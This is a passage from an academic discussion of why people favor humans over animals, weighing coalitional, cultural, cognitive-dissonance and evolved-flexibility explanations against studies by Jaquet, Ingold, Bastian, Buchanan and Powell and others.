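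Jaquet's evidence that people see animals as outsiders comes from six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues. In one, British participants drew a line from each name on a list to the word that suited it best. Some of the words suggested humans ("citizen") and others suggested animals ("wild"). Participants matched French names with animal words more often than they did English names.

This shows that people associate foreigners with animals, but it fits poorly with the idea that humanity is the in-group, because the French are human and should be on the same side as the English. The participants seem instead to have reserved full humanity for their own nation. The result also doesn't explain why animals ranked low to begin with. Someone taught by a priest or a parent that animals are inferior could just as easily use animal words to belittle the French.

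The next step, telling who belongs to which group, is simple here. Humans have a distinctive shape, walk on two legs, talk and usually wear clothes. Jaquet observes that people can always tell at a glance whether a creature is human. Race, nationality and religion are harder to judge.

Finally, people's attitudes toward animals resemble their attitudes toward human outsiders. They generalize about animals, deny them sophisticated thoughts and emotions, and believe that human interests matter more. People who accept speciesist claims are also more likely to accept racist and sexist ones, which Jaquet attributes to a common root in tribalism. Jaquet adds that people feel more empathy for abused animals that are more closely related to humans, as if they saw apes as closer to the in-group than alligators. The Polish participants who favored dogs over chimpanzees don't fit this pattern, although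 Jaquet allows that resemblance is only one of several influences. The kinship explanation would also predict a preference for animals that resemble us.

Jaquet allows that tribalism may not be the only cause. The discomfort of eating animals while caring about them may also push people toward the belief that animals matter less. Jaquet also leaves open whether tribalism is an adaptation or a by-product. The evidence establishes only a resemblance between two sets of attitudes. A common cause could reasonably explain it, but people could also have learned to despise animals first and then applied the same habits to foreigners.

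### Similarity, reputation and reciprocity

Caviola and colleagues end *Humans first* with a related account, which they describe as speculative because little evidence bears on it directly. They accept that people's in-groups would typically be "far smaller than humanity itself". But people also favor those who resemble them, and any human looks, talks and behaves much more like them than a pig does. Because the gap between humans and animals seems so wide, they expect people to favor humans over animals particularly strongly.

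They think reputation adds to this, because people who seem fair attract partners. Someone who says that everyone may put their own kind first appears even-handed and still gets to put humans first, much like an American who says "America first" and doesn't mind the French saying "France first". In the experiments, many people allowed intelligent aliens to favor their own species. But the audience is always human, and humans are unlikely to object to hearing that they are simply worth more, so reputation could encourage that view too.

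This hypothesis does not make clear why a wish to please the audience, which should have produced loyalty to the tribe, would also have produced loyalty to humanity. For most of the past, a speaker's audience was human, but it was also mostly the speaker's own people. They would presumably have been at least as pleased to hear that they mattered more than the tribe across the river as to hear that humans mattered most.

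The other part of the account is reciprocity. People gain nothing by explaining to a hen why they put her last, because she wouldn't understand and couldn't become a better partner if she did. Caviola and colleagues use this mainly to explain why people give less weight to individuals with simpler minds. It explains speciesism less well, since a newborn baby would understand no more than the hen. People protect orphaned babies and adults with severe cognitive disabilities, even when they have no relatives whose goodwill might be useful.

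Someone who abandoned a baby would surely look like a dangerous partner to other humans. But according to Caviola and colleagues, so would someone who was cruel to animals, because cruelty suggests a lack of empathy that could one day hurt people. We would still need to know why neglecting a baby damages a reputation so much more than neglecting a piglet. The obvious answer is that people already think babies matter more, which is what the account was meant to explain.

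### Humanity was never a coalition

The coalitional view faces a problem of scale. Tooby and Cosmides write that ancestral coalitions ranged from pairs to, rarely, hundreds of individuals. Jaquet has in mind tribes of a few thousand people, whose members had to trust others they had never met. There is good evidence of such tribes from at least 50,000 years ago. But no tribe included everyone, and humanity as a whole has never followed a common plan or shared out the proceeds. The rivals that made coalitions worth joining were also human, so selection of this kind should have made people wary of the strangers they now save in rescue dilemmas.

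Defenders can reply that the preference for humans is a by-product of an evolved habit of looking for markers of alliance. No racial group was ever a coalition in our ancestors' world, but people came to treat race as such a marker. This required only the evolved habit and a society in which race predicted who lived and worked together. Being human could trigger the same response even if humanity was never a coalition.

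The comparison with race holds only if species also predicts alliances. Species does predict who could join an alliance, since nearly everyone who has ever helped a given woman, shared food with her or taken her side was human. But nearly everyone who has ever cheated or attacked her was human too, so she can't tell from someone's species whether he would join her alliance or her enemy's.

A defender might add that people use whatever boundary separates the individuals in front of them. If the choice is between a stranger and a pig, the stranger is closer, and hostility between tribes is irrelevant. The preference for humans would then depend on the alternatives, and there is some evidence that it does. In Topolski and colleagues' bus dilemma, people were much more willing to save a pet over a foreign tourist if the pet was their own. Both pets are animals, so the relationship must have made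 much of the difference. That relationship may have been love rather than alliance, and the experiment couldn't separate the two.

### Animals are not rivals

Even if humans can count as "us", animals probably aren't "them" in the sense that coalitional bias requires. Van Vugt and Park argue in *The Tribal Instinct Hypothesis* that people reserve their strongest group feelings for groups that fit a "tribal template", such as nations, ethnic groups and sports teams. People also differ in height and handedness, but those differences don't lead to group conflict.

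Feelings about tribal outsiders center on danger. In one experiment that Van Vugt and Park describe, Canadian students sat in either a dark or a well-lit room and rated Canadians and Iraqis. Darkness increased their bias in favor of Canadians in ratings of hostility and trustworthiness, but made no difference to how ignorant or open-minded they thought each group was.

Farm animals don't fit the template well. Pigs don't form alliances or plan attacks, and people who eat them rarely consider them treacherous and are usually closer to indifferent. Some animals do frighten people, and Caviola and colleagues suggest that a long history of hunting and being hunted may have left a bias against animals specifically. But that bias would be a separate cause, and it would operate whether or not people thought of humanity as a team.

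The best reply is that people can favor their own side without having an enemy. Tajfel's teenagers favored their own group even though they had no quarrel with each other, and charity groups were enough to change how people sorted others by race. Van Vugt and Park consider a similar explanation for conflict between human groups, that it is a side effect of people's readiness to help their companions. They reject it because it can't explain why people are sometimes openly hostile to outsiders rather than mildly distrustful. But people show little hostility toward pigs, so this kind of explanation might work for speciesism even though it fails for war.

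This reply weakens the coalitional theory considerably. If people favor humans because they are used to cooperating with them, rival alliances, raids and loyalty in battle are no longer needed to explain the favoritism. An ordinary habit of helping one's companions would be enough, and that explanation is hard to distinguish from Midgley's view that bonds within a species matter to social creatures.

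### Whether the view predicts anything

Coalitional explanations are also suspiciously easy to produce after the fact. If people save a stranger over their own dog, the explanation is that they are favoring the human side, and if they save the dog, they are favoring the family. If they rank a coral reef above foreigners, it is because foreigners are outsiders. Because the theory can explain all of these results, it gives little guidance about which to expect.

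The by-product account has a partial answer, because it predicts what should make people stop favoring a group, though not which groups they will favor. Researchers had tried for decades to make people sort each other less by race, without success. Kurzban and colleagues predicted that cues to alliance would reduce sorting by race, and would reduce sorting by sex much less. Pietraszewski's results could have refuted these predictions but were consistent with them.

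The claim that the account extends to species has not yet passed a test like this. Jaquet cites no comparable experiment and relies mostly on the resemblance between attitudes to animals and attitudes to human outsiders. Jaquet does predict that philosophers who debate speciesism should have especially strong speciesist intuitions, because the subject constantly reminds them of the boundary between humans and other animals. Yet Jaquet also says that most animal ethicists think speciesism is wrong. They may feel the intuition and overrule it, or opponents of speciesism may be more likely to enter the field. Researchers could test the prediction by reminding a randomly chosen group of people of the boundary and seeing whether they favored humans more than others did.

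A more direct test would adapt the basketball experiments. Participants would join one of two search teams, each made up of people and dogs, and then choose between saving a dog from their own team and a person from the other. If the coalitional view is right, they should favor the human less than participants without a team do. The dogs would have to be equally appealing and familiar, so that affection couldn't explain the difference. If people have simply learned that humans rank above animals, a dog's team should matter much less. If Pietraszewski and colleagues are right about peaceful cooperation, the effect should appear even when the teams are not in conflict.

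The view also implies that favoritism toward humans would weaken when humans are fighting each other. People at war would be less inclined than in peacetime to save a civilian from the other side over a dog, even if they thought no worse of that civilian's intelligence or capacity to suffer. An attack on all of humanity would strengthen favoritism toward humans.

Another test is whether people are spiteful toward animals. Participants in minimal-group experiments accepted less money for their own group to stay further ahead of the other group. If favoritism toward humans works the same way, we should expect some people to accept a smaller benefit for humans to keep animals worse off, even when the animals' gain would take nothing away from humans. People who are merely indifferent to animals would let them have the gain.

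Van Vugt and Park also predict a difference between men and women, because they think men did most of the fighting between ancestral groups. In one of their experiments, participants could contribute money to a shared fund. When they believed they were competing with other universities, 92 percent of men contributed, compared with 57 percent when there was no competition. The figures for women were 53 and 51 percent. If favoritism toward humans draws on the same psychology, a threat to humanity should increase it more in men than in women. Boys' upbringing might produce the same pattern, so this result would be weaker evidence than a change caused by switching a dog's team.

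Finally, researchers could compare societies. Favoritism toward arbitrary groups varies between countries, so if the coalitional view is right, people should discount animals' interests most in the countries where they favor such groups most. If the discount instead varied with religion, diet or farming, and was unrelated to favoritism toward arbitrary groups, coalitional psychology probably wouldn't be its main source.

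## The view that favoritism toward humans is a recent cultural product

The cultural-construction view holds that practices and doctrines made people put humans first. If so, people with a different history might rank humans and animals quite differently, or not rank them at all. Defenders can point to three developments: people began to herd and own animals, religious and philosophical teachers set humanity apart from nature, and people who ate animals found it comfortable to believe that animals mattered little.

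The claim that favoritism toward humans is recent has three versions. The strongest is that the preference itself is recent, so people once gave no extra weight to humans. A weaker version is that people have long favored humans but used to discount animals' interests less. The weakest is that only the ideology is recent, meaning the explicit belief that humans are separate from the rest of nature and above it. Evidence that the ideology is recent is not evidence that the preference is too. Similarly, written laws against murder are only a few thousand years old, but people surely condemned murder before anyone could write.

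Whether this favoritism counts as recent also depends on the timescale. People have kept herds for roughly ten thousand years, which is a long time for a custom but a small part of our species' history.

### Hunters who treat animals as persons

Cree hunters in northern Canada traditionally believe that an animal presents itself to the hunter on purpose. The anthropologist Tim Ingold describes their view in "From Trust to Domination", a chapter of Manning and Serpell's *Animals and Human Society* (1994). The hunter eats the meat, but the animal's soul goes free and takes on flesh again. It will not come back to a hunter who has treated it badly. He can offend it by butchering it carelessly, disposing of its bones improperly, causing it needless pain, killing more than people need, or failing to share the meat with everyone who needs it.

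Ingold calls this a relationship of trust. You can depend on a friend's help, but if you force him to help, you are no longer treating him as a friend. In the same way, the Cree hunter depends on animals that are free to stay away, so he has to keep on good terms with them.

Other northern peoples have similar beliefs. The Ojibwa recognize nonhuman persons, who may help someone or turn on him. According to the anthropologist Richard Nelson, the Koyukon of Alaska think the proper role of humans is to serve a nature more powerful than they are. This is close to the reverse of the idea that humans rule over nature, although it doesn't mean that each individual animal outranks people.

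The anthropologist Philippe Descola calls such outlooks animism. He contrasts them with naturalism, the modern Western assumption that humans have the same kind of body as animals but a different kind of mind. Eduardo Viveiros de Castro has described Amazonian peoples who believe that animals see themselves as persons. Ingold, in *A Naturalist Abroad in the Museum of Ontology*, disputes much of Descola's scheme, but he too wants to see what happens if scholars start from animism when they compare societies.

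This research is a problem for the coalitional view, which *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism* (Jaquet 2023) extends to people all over the world. The Ojibwa distinguish humans from other beings, but on Ingold's account the boundary is easy to cross and their society includes beings on both sides of it, so animals are not outsiders.

Some anthropologists think that hunters speak metaphorically when they say that animals share with them. Ingold finds this reading arrogant because it assumes that the Western division between nature and society is correct and that the hunters have confused the two. Whether hunters act on what they say matters more to the question of origins than who is right about nature, and the rules about bones and meat suggest that they do.

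A more serious problem is that foragers differ from one another. The anthropologist James Woodburn reported that the Hadza of Tanzania rely on their environment in general and don't build up relationships with particular resources. Ingold replies that if Woodburn is right, the Hadza are probably an exception. But nobody knows which of today's foragers most resemble the people of 20,000 years ago, and the Cree have had just as long a history since then as Londoners have. The Cree example therefore shows that people can live without an ideology of human supremacy, but not that everyone once did.

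### Respect is not equal weight

The Cree also kill the animals they regard as persons. Hunting peoples are well known for abhorring violence between humans, as Ingold notes, but they don't see a successful hunt as violent because they believe the animal has given itself up. They don't believe that humans offer themselves as food in this way, and an ordinary need for food justifies killing a caribou but not a human.

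The Cree do not necessarily discount the caribou's interests. If its soul will soon have a new body, the caribou loses less by dying than it seems to, so its interest in living would not be similar to that of a hunter who might starve.

Respect for animals doesn't settle whether hunters favor humans either, because people can respect someone whose interests they would put last in an emergency. A soldier, for example, may salute an enemy and then shoot him. We would need to know whom a Cree hunter would pull from a river if a child and a caribou calf were drowning and he could reach only one. Ingold's chapter is mainly about how hunters understand their relationship with animals, and it reports no evidence about such choices.

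Self-interest could also explain the hunters' restraint. In the Cree view, an animal that a hunter has mistreated can take revenge by staying away, and his family will then go hungry. If moral rules come from bargaining, as Tooby and Cosmides argued, the Cree have a reason to bargain with animals. They may treat animals well because they think animals have power over them, in which case we can infer little from it about how much anyone cares about the animals' suffering.

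### What herding changed

Herders control the animals they depend on, whereas the animals that hunters depend on are free to stay away. Ingold thinks this move from trust to domination was the real change behind what Western scholars call domestication. A herder may be attentive and even kind, but he decides when his animals eat, where they go and when they die, and his tools include the whip, spur, harness and hobble (a strap that ties an animal's legs together). The animals have roughly the standing of children in a patriarch's household. The herder looks after them, and people no longer believe that the animals also look after him.

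Herding also turned animals into property. The archaeologist Pierre Ducos defined domestication as the point at which living animals become objects in a group's economy that people can own, inherit and exchange. This suggests a simple explanation of the discount. Someone who sells calves every spring has a reason not to dwell on what a cow feels when her calves are taken away, and children who grow up watching him will learn to see cattle as goods to sell.

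Ingold does not accept that herders see animals as objects. Marx claimed that the owner of an animal is not its lord and master, since animals have no will to overcome. As far as Ingold knows, no herding people agrees. A whip is useful only against a creature that can feel pain and might otherwise refuse. In his view, herders still see animals as beings that act and suffer but rank them below free men, much as slave owners rank slaves.

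That comparison limits what herding can explain. If a free man stands above both his slave and his ox, the ranking isn't based on species. Ingold argues that domination affected relations among people as well, and reports that when reindeer hunters in northern Eurasia became herders, equal sharing gave way to a hierarchy of herding leaders and their assistants. Herding may have taught people to rank others, but it doesn't explain a preference for humans as such, which would place even slaves and assistants above animals.

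The order of events is also uncertain. Owning animals could have led people to care less about them, but people who already cared less would have found it easier to start owning them. Comparing neighboring hunters and herders could show whether herders care less about animals, but not which came first.

### What teachers added

The sharp line between humanity and nature probably comes more from Western thought than from herding. According to Ingold, that tradition places animals entirely within nature but humans only half in it, with bodies that belong to nature and minds that rise above it.

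Aristotle's ladder of being became part of medieval Christian philosophy, and Hopster finds traces of it in modern science. The naturalist Carl Linnaeus kept its lower rungs as the kingdoms of minerals, plants and animals. Darwin broke with much of the tradition but still wrote of higher and lower animals, and his German popularizer Ernst Haeckel put humanity at the top of the evolutionary tree. Some thinkers dissented, though not always radically. Plutarch warned that anyone who killed an animal might be killing a reincarnated human, which is a reason to spare the animal for the human's sake.

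The historian Lynn White made the most famous case against religious teaching in a 1967 essay on the roots of the ecological crisis. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over other creatures. In passages quoted by the University of Exeter, White argued that Christianity had separated man from nature and taught that God wanted man to exploit it. He said older inhibitions against doing so then crumbled, and people could use nature "in a mood of indifference to the feelings of natural objects". He called Western Christianity the most human-centered religion the world had seen.

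White's critics have attacked both the history and the theology. Attfield, in *Social History, Religion, and Technology*, endorses the historian Elspeth Whitney's objection that White attributed medieval technology to a single cause. Attfield also sympathizes with her complaint that White, like some of his religious opponents, overemphasized individual beliefs and neglected economics and institutions. For example, a landowner with a new plow and a market for his grain has reasons to clear a forest regardless of what his church teaches. Attfield still thinks that beliefs and values are part of the explanation.

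Christians can also read their own teaching differently. Santa Clara University's *Seeing Creation Aright* suggests that if only humans can make ethical decisions, they may have a duty to look after every other creature. White proposed Saint Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for environmentalists. He admired Francis for treating all creatures as equals and rejecting human rule over them, according to *Lynn White (Science, 1967)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay. Francis had the same scriptures as the people White blamed, so something other than the text must have made the domineering reading more popular. Perhaps most readers already put humans first.

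The doctrine that God gave humans dominion over animals may have codified an older preference. The people who wrote Genesis belonged to a society that had kept sheep and goats for thousands of years, and they may have been explaining an arrangement they saw every day. The doctrine could still have had an effect, since a belief can strengthen the practice it justifies and pass it on to people who have never kept livestock.

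White was explaining why people exploit nature, not how they weigh a human's interests against an animal's. Someone might refuse to dam a river and still save a child before a dog. If Christianity were the main source of the preference for humans, we would expect the preference to be much weaker where few people are Christian. Yet students in Taiwan, where few people are, answered O'Neill and Petrinovich's dilemmas much as American students did. Other traditions could have taught them something similar, but in that case the preference doesn't depend on any particular doctrine.

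Doctrine also fits the preference poorly because, as Ingold (2021) argues in *Posthuman Prehistory*, Enlightenment thinkers used "human" to mean either a biological species or a civilized condition. People could belong to the species without having reached the condition. When Darwin visited Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, he accepted that its inhabitants belonged to his species, but he wrote that the difference between "savage" and civilized man was greater than that between a wild and a domesticated animal.

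The ideology that ranked humanity above nature also ranked many human beings close to animals. Yet adults today usually put even an unnamed foreigner before a dog. If they learned this from a doctrine, it was a more egalitarian version than Darwin's, one in which every human being counts. The idea that all humans rank above animals may be the most recent part of the ideology.

This part of the case shows that particular thinkers developed the ideology, that it changed over the centuries, and that the Cree and Koyukon did not have it. But most ideologies have a history, including those that justify feelings as old as parental love, so the history of this one doesn't show that favoritism toward humans is itself recent.

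### Eating animals and thinking less of them

In most societies, few people are owners or preachers, but nearly everyone eats meat. Psychologists have used the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behavior conflicts with their beliefs, to study how eating meat might affect what people believe about animals. To reduce this discomfort, smokers who know that smoking is harmful can quit or persuade themselves that the evidence is weak.

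In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet thinks that most meat-eaters believe it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, but know at some level that their meals do so. Psychologists call this conflict the meat paradox. A few people resolve it by giving up meat. Many more adjust their beliefs, deciding that meat is necessary, that animals have simple minds, or that animal suffering matters much less than human suffering. The last of these beliefs is speciesist, and Jaquet argues that people adopt it because it is convenient.

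Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then answer questions about animals. Those who ate beef rated a cow's moral status lower and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general.

The best-known experiments are in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012). In one, 66 meat-eating students in Australia saw pictures of a cow and a sheep. They read that one animal would move to another paddock and go on grazing, and that the other would go to an abattoir. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far each animal had 15 mental capacities, including pain, fear, joy and planning. The grazing animal scored 4.30 on average and the one bound for the abattoir 4.08. But the students always rated the grazing animal first, so they might simply have become less generous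 as they went along.

The team's next experiment ruled this out. It began with 128 students, who rated either a cow or a sheep and then spent about 20 minutes on an unrelated task. They then learned they would taste food, possibly meat, and eight dropped out because they didn't want to eat meat. The rest each wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat and half an apple.

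While they waited to eat, the students rated the animal they had just written about. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting an apple, from 4.40 to 4.38. Both groups had spent the same time thinking about where meat comes from, so the prospect of eating the meat made the difference.

Later researchers have confirmed part of this. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the abattoir experiment with 959 American meat-eaters and found a slightly weaker effect, though they too always presented the grazing animal first. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order and found an even smaller effect. Neither team repeated the tasting experiment, the most informative of the three.

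| Experiment | Rating without the reminder or before the task | Rating with the reminder or after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, abattoir | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Bastian and colleagues, expecting meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Bastian and colleagues, expecting an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, abattoir | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Tan and colleagues, harm to a cow or pig | 4.84 | 4.64 |

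It is less certain that discomfort causes the change. In the tasting experiment, students whose ratings fell further reported slightly less negative feeling (a correlation of −0.19), which may mean that lowering the animal's rating made them feel better. Tan and colleagues found no significant link of this kind, but they did find in two studies that people more committed to eating meat lowered their ratings more, which fits the theory. If the theory is right, people who care about animals should also feel more conflict and lower their ratings more, but in the first of those studies neither empathy for animals nor solidarity with them predicted a larger drop.

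### Whether dissonance creates the preference or adds to it

These effects, a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, are too small to turn an animal seen as an equal into one ranked far below humans. But each experiment covers only one reminder or one meal, and people eat thousands of meals. Bastian and colleagues suggest that beliefs that ease discomfort about eating animals may become embedded in people's minds and cultures. A boy who asks where bacon comes from might then learn such a belief before he feels any discomfort. This is plausible, but an hour-long experiment can't test it.

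Most of the ratings also concern animals' minds, not the weight of their interests. Jaquet and the philosopher Florian Cova therefore asked about speciesism directly, in work summarized in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* (Hill and Bertrand, 2020). Meat-eaters read either ethical or non-ethical reasons to avoid meat, then rated their agreement with statements such as "We should always elevate the interests of humans over the interests of animals" from 1 to 6. Those who read the ethical reasons agreed more, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.2, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 for those who read the non-ethical reasons. The 81 vegetarians averaged about 2.

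Jaquet concludes that dissonance is the main cause of speciesist belief, since the meat-eaters hold that belief and the vegetarians apparently don't. Hill and Bertrand think dissonance may only strengthen a belief people already hold. They imagine a survey in the United States before the Civil War, in which slave owners who have just read moral objections to slavery agree with racist statements a little more than other slave owners do, while people without slaves disagree only mildly. We wouldn't conclude that the owners' discomfort had created racism, because people without slaves would be somewhat racist too.

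Jaquet could reply that people avoid the ends of a scale, so a vegetarian who answers 2 may reject speciesism entirely. Hill and Bertrand answer that, in this case, the scale can't be used to distinguish mild speciesists from people who aren't speciesist. They add that a person can deny that human interests should *always* come first and still think that they sometimes should. Also, people who care a lot about animals are more likely to become vegetarians, so what they eat may not explain the gap between the two groups.

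Dogs are another difficulty because, as Hill and Bertrand point out, most people in the West rank them below humans even though hardly anyone there eats them. Perhaps people who discount the animals they eat come to discount all other animals too. The beef-eaters in Loughnan and colleagues' experiment lost some concern for animals in general. But if the discount spreads so easily, it is odd that it stops exactly at the human species.

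The mechanism also requires people to be eating animals, and not each other, before they can feel uncomfortable about it. Hunger could have been enough to start the practice, since an animal is often easier and safer to kill than a person whose armed relatives might retaliate. On that account, people first ate the animals they could catch and later came to believe that those animals mattered less.

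If that is how it happened, though, the belief need not be recent. People ate meat for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone kept a herd, and if killing an animal made them uneasy, they had as much reason to want a comforting belief as shoppers do now. The Cree may have found a different comfort in the belief that animals offer themselves and then return in new bodies, which lets hunters kill them without thinking that they matter any less. This is only a guess about why the Cree believe it, but it suggests that the discomfort could be very old and that the belief that animals are inferior is one of several ways to relieve it.

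### How old the discount and the preference are

It is reasonable to think that people discount animals' interests more than they used to. A Cree hunter who kills more than his community needs has done something wrong, whereas industrial farmers confine and kill billions of animals a year, partly to make meat a little cheaper. But how people treat animals is a poor guide to how much weight they give animals' interests. The farmers' customers never see the animals, and many say they object to the conditions. A hunter who could refrigerate meat and sell it in a distant market might well kill more than his community needs.

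Nobody seems to have measured the discount in enough kinds of society to tell. Jacobs and colleagues note that there is little evidence from other cultures even on the meat paradox, which psychologists have studied for over a decade. The three strands of the cultural case lead to different predictions. If ownership lowered the status of animals, the discount should be much larger among herders than among hunters who live nearby. If doctrine caused the discount, the biggest difference should be between people who have absorbed the Western idea of nature and people who haven't, whether or not they keep animals. If self-justification caused it, the discount should depend on how much meat people eat and how much killing animals troubles them.

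The evidence doesn't show whether the preference itself is recent or ancient. To show that it is recent, one would have to find a society in which people gave a human no more weight than an animal with similar interests. The ethnography of animals as persons doesn't describe such a society. The people it describes apologize to animals, fear them and share a world with them, but they still eat animals and don't eat their neighbors. This doesn't show that the preference is ancient, because they may spare their neighbors for other reasons, such as fear of revenge. Children favor humans less than adults do, but that doesn't show that the preference is recent, because each generation could be relearning something very old.

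## The view that culture directs an evolved, flexible disposition

The coalitional and cultural explanations could each be partly right. People may inherit a tendency to favor their own group but no preference for humans over pigs. Most would then treat humanity as their group because they grow up in societies that do.

Coalitional theorists also accept that people can learn new boundaries, such as the one between two basketball teams, but they think people learn them by tracking who sides with whom. On the flexible view, a child can learn the boundary from a parent, a priest or a law, and how much it matters to her depends partly on how dangerous her surroundings are.

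### Conditional traits

Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop. The armor takes energy to grow and slows the flea down, so a flea in a safe pond does better without it. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic. Selection favored a rule, roughly "grow armor if predators are around", which produces different bodies in different ponds.

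In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell compare morality to the water flea, which grows armor when it detects signs of predators. They call a morality exclusivist if it restricts concern to one's own group, and inclusivist if it rejects such restrictions, including those based on species. They propose that people develop exclusivist attitudes when they grow up with signs that outsiders will attack them, exploit them, compete for scarce resources or infect them. But a group that treats every stranger as an enemy loses chances to trade, marry and form alliances. Where the signs of threat are weak, more inclusive attitudes can develop. Because moralities can be more or less inclusive, Buchanan and Powell suggest that the response may be more like a dial than a switch.

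Selection would have produced a flexible response only if conditions varied, so that openness to strangers was sometimes advantageous. Buchanan and Powell think it was, and cite evidence of long-distance trade, marriage between groups and military alliances.

Culture affects how strongly people favor their own group because people learn about most threats from each other. This lets them learn which neighbors are murderous without being attacked first, but it also spreads false alarms, especially when powerful people benefit from them. Culture can also change who belongs to the group, so that a minority within a society comes to count as outsiders.

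Some of Buchanan and Powell's evidence is about how people treat other people, not animals. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a stranger a share of some money, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly than people from societies without them. This shows that institutions matter, but a purely cultural theory would also predict that. For the effect of threat, Buchanan and Powell rely partly on Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that xenophobia and ethnocentrism are more common in cultures with high rates of infectious disease. But places with a lot of disease also tend to be poor and badly governed, so disease may not be the cause.

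### The argument against evoconservatives

Buchanan and Powell developed their theory in reply to writers they call evoconservatives, who infer from evolution that moral concern has firm limits. The philosopher Stephen Asma, for example, argues that moral emotions can't extend to all strangers and animals. The judge Richard Posner defended favoring humans on similar grounds in a debate with Peter Singer. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt writes that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish."

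Buchanan and Powell find several claims mixed together here: that people can't really live by an inclusive morality, that inclusive gains won't last, that concern has already spread about as far as it can, and that attempts to extend it will meet resistance. They largely accept the last claim but think little follows from it about any particular reform.

Buchanan and Powell cite laws protecting animals against the claim that people can't live by an inclusive morality. Many developed countries ban blood sports and restrict experiments on some species, and the public pays to enforce these laws. Such laws would be hard to explain if morality were only a bargain among individuals who can help or harm each other, because animals can't bargain. Nobody has shown that norms which go against evolved inclinations must collapse, and models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson suggest that punishment can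 keep almost any norm in place. People also already accept duties to millions of fellow citizens they will never meet, so anyone who thinks concern must stop at the nation needs to explain how it expanded that far.

Evoconservatives may also be wrong to focus on love, since a voter can support a law that gives hens more room without feeling anything for them.

These arguments weaken the idea that concern must stop at the tribe. They do less to weaken the idea that people will always discount animals' interests to some extent, since someone who wants to ban cockfighting may still save one human rather than a hundred dogs. The laws show that many people give animals some weight, but those people could still discount animals' interests very heavily.

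Buchanan and Powell also emphasize people's ability to state the rules they have been following, notice arbitrary limits in them and revise them. British abolitionists used this ability when they arranged for freed slaves to give public lectures, which undermined the belief that Africans were not rational enough to have rights. Buchanan, summarizing the later book *Our Moral Fate*, describes tribalism as branding outsiders as incapable of reasoning. That is factually wrong about human outsiders, but pigs can't give lectures to show that they can reason, so their defenders have to persuade people that suffering matters even in a creature that can't argue.

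### Whether threat explains the treatment of chickens

Farmed chickens, like pigs, are not rivals to humans. They can carry disease, but few shoppers discount their interests out of fear. If people exclude others from moral concern to protect themselves from threats, it is unclear why they would exclude chickens.

Buchanan and Powell give a different explanation for animals, which resembles Vinding's argument about predation. They argue that groups that used animals freely would have outcompeted groups that gave them moral standing. The same objection applies, because people can care about an animal and still kill it. The explanation also implies that threat was not what originally excluded animals, so the fading of threats gives no particular reason to expect people to include them.

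We can repair the theory by making concern depend on need as well as fear. A family that will starve without its goat can hardly put the goat's interests first, while a family with a supermarket nearby can. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it becomes widespread and stable only in very favorable conditions. Whether it extends to animals would then depend on how much people rely on using them, even among people who are perfectly safe from their neighbors.

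Greater security might also do little to reduce the preference for humans if that preference is favoritism without hostility, as people's indifference to pigs suggests. Buchanan and Powell note that favoritism toward one's own group varies less between cultures and situations than hostility toward outsiders does, and that favoritism alone can lead to serious discrimination.

### Kasperbauer's account of animals as a threat

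In *Subhuman*, the philosopher T. J. Kasperbauer (2017) traces both positive and negative attitudes toward animals to a worry that they threaten our humanness. Kasperbauer argues that animals can threaten people psychologically as well as physically, by reminding them that they too will die and by raising doubts about whether humans are superior.

This psychological threat adds to older dangers. Our ancestors hunted animals, were hunted by them and caught diseases from them, so selection should have favored some negative feelings toward animals. But domesticated animals and pets were useful, which favored warmer feelings toward them. According to *Subhuman*, people manage this conflict through infrahumanization, denying that some individuals have qualities they consider distinctively human. This places an animal at the edge of the group, as when a family considers the dog a member but hesitates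 to let it sleep in the bed.

The account combines a group-based response, which people also have to foreigners, with responses specific to animals. It therefore explains better than the coalitional view why people can be fond of an animal, disgusted by it and sure of its inferiority at once. It also offers an explanation of attitudes to chickens, since any creature that bleeds and dies could be an unwelcome reminder that humans do too.

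The appeal to disgust is the most doubtful part of this view. Kasperbauer, in *Animals as disgust elicitors* (2015), proposed only as a hypothesis that people cope with disgust at animals by attributing inferior minds to them. *Cultural and biological evolutionary perspectives on disgust* reports that some disgust researchers doubt that disgust evolved to neutralize reminders that humans are animals, because they think selection is unlikely to have shaped disgust to solve such a problem. The idea that disgust protects people from disease is better supported. But if disease and danger explained the species discount, people should discount rats and tigers much more than rabbits. In Caviola and Capraro's research, people gave dogs about the same moral status as elephants, which are far more dangerous to be near. Fear and disgust may affect how much people like an animal more than how much they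 think it matters.

### Gene-culture coevolution

People might also discount chickens simply because everyone around them does. Research on gene-culture coevolution, the process in which customs change which genes are useful and the genes that spread make new customs possible, suggests why people would be ready to copy this attitude. Dairy farming is the standard example. Where people kept herds for milk, adults who could digest it had an advantage, so the genes for digesting milk became common, and people could then rely on milk even more.

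Richerson and Boyd apply the idea to cooperation. About five million years ago, our ancestors lived in small groups held together by kinship and reciprocity. Over the past several hundred thousand years, humans became able to accumulate culture, each generation adding to what it had learned. This allowed larger and more cooperative societies, which in turn favored new social instincts suited to life in tribes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) call this the tribal social instincts hypothesis. Richerson and Henrich (2012) acknowledge in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions to Solve Collective Action Problems* that researchers still dispute how large a part this process played in early human populations.

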